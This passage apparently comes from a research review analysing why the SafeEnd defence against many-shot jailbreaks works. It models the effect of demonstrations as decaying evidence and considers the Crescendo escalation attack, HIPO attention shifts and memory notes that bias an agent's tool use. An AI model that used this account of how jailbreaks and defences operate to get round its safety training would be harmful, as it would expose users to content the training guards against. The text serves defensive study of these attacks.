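At γ = 1 this is ordinary Bayes' rule. At γ = 0.92, a piece of evidence keeps 26% of its weight after 16 further demonstrations and 7% after 32.

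The SafeEnd results fit this pattern surprisingly well. The refusal example lowered the log-odds of the many-shot attack succeeding by 0.23 when placed at the start, 0.86 in the middle and 3.68 at the end. Each move of 16 demonstrations toward the end made the effect about four times as large, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.92. Results on a second set of requests give nearly the same value. The calculation is rough, since it uses averages over many requests, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the undefended success rate of 63.5% is for 32 or 64 demonstrations.

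With the same discount, the total evidence for compliance would reach 93% of its maximum after 32 demonstrations, so more demonstrations should add almost nothing. This fits SafeEnd's continued success against attacks with up to 256 demonstrations, but not the results for Claude 2.0, whose compliance was still rising at 205. The formula also discounts the model's starting odds. Odds of 1,000 to 1 against compliance would shrink to less than 2 to 1 after 32 uninformative exchanges, so ordinary conversation would nearly erase the effect of safety training. A workable version would have to exempt the starting odds, which come from the weights, and discount old demonstrations more slowly.

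Alternatively, the model could use the order of events as evidence. A reader would expect more compliance from an assistant that refused once, then gave in and complied 32 times, than from one that complied 32 times before refusing, even though the counts are identical. This form of character inference doesn't require forgetting, but it drops the assumption that each exchange is independent evidence about a fixed character. Copying the most recent reply would also give the late refusal more influence.

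Unlike the other positions, the final position in the SafeEnd test also puts another request and a refusal between the attacker's request and the model's reply, so the model might simply lose track of what it was asked. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the model could evidently still find and answer harmless requests. With SafeEnd, Llama-3.1-8B solved 77.8% of a set of school math problems, compared with 78.1% without it, and wrongly refused only slightly more harmless requests. Placing the refusal just before the attacker's request, after all the harmful demonstrations, would show how much of the effect comes from recency alone.

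SafeEnd's success against Crescendo has another possible explanation. If escalation works because the model misclassifies the final request as harmless, an openly harmful request followed by a refusal could make it more likely to treat the conversation as suspicious, without changing its estimate of its own character.

### Remedies that change several things at once

A remedy aimed at one process often changes another. *HIPO* trains models to comply with their system prompts and does not manipulate attention directly. But when the trained model began a reply, it gave more attention to the distant system prompt and less to the user's nearby message than the original model did. Attention measurements alone can't show whether the training worked by reversing attention decay or whether the shift resulted from the model learning which instructions matter.

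*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined a related failure, in which stored notes about a user bias how an agent uses its tools. The biased notes drew attention away from the user's request and the tool's description. They also pushed the agent's activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave that way. When synonyms replaced the words in the notes that overlapped with the task, measured drift fell from 0.331 to 0.237, so matching words accounted for a little over a quarter of the effect. A remedy that restored attention or reversed the activation shift might also have reduced the drift, and each success taken alone would have pointed to a different cause.
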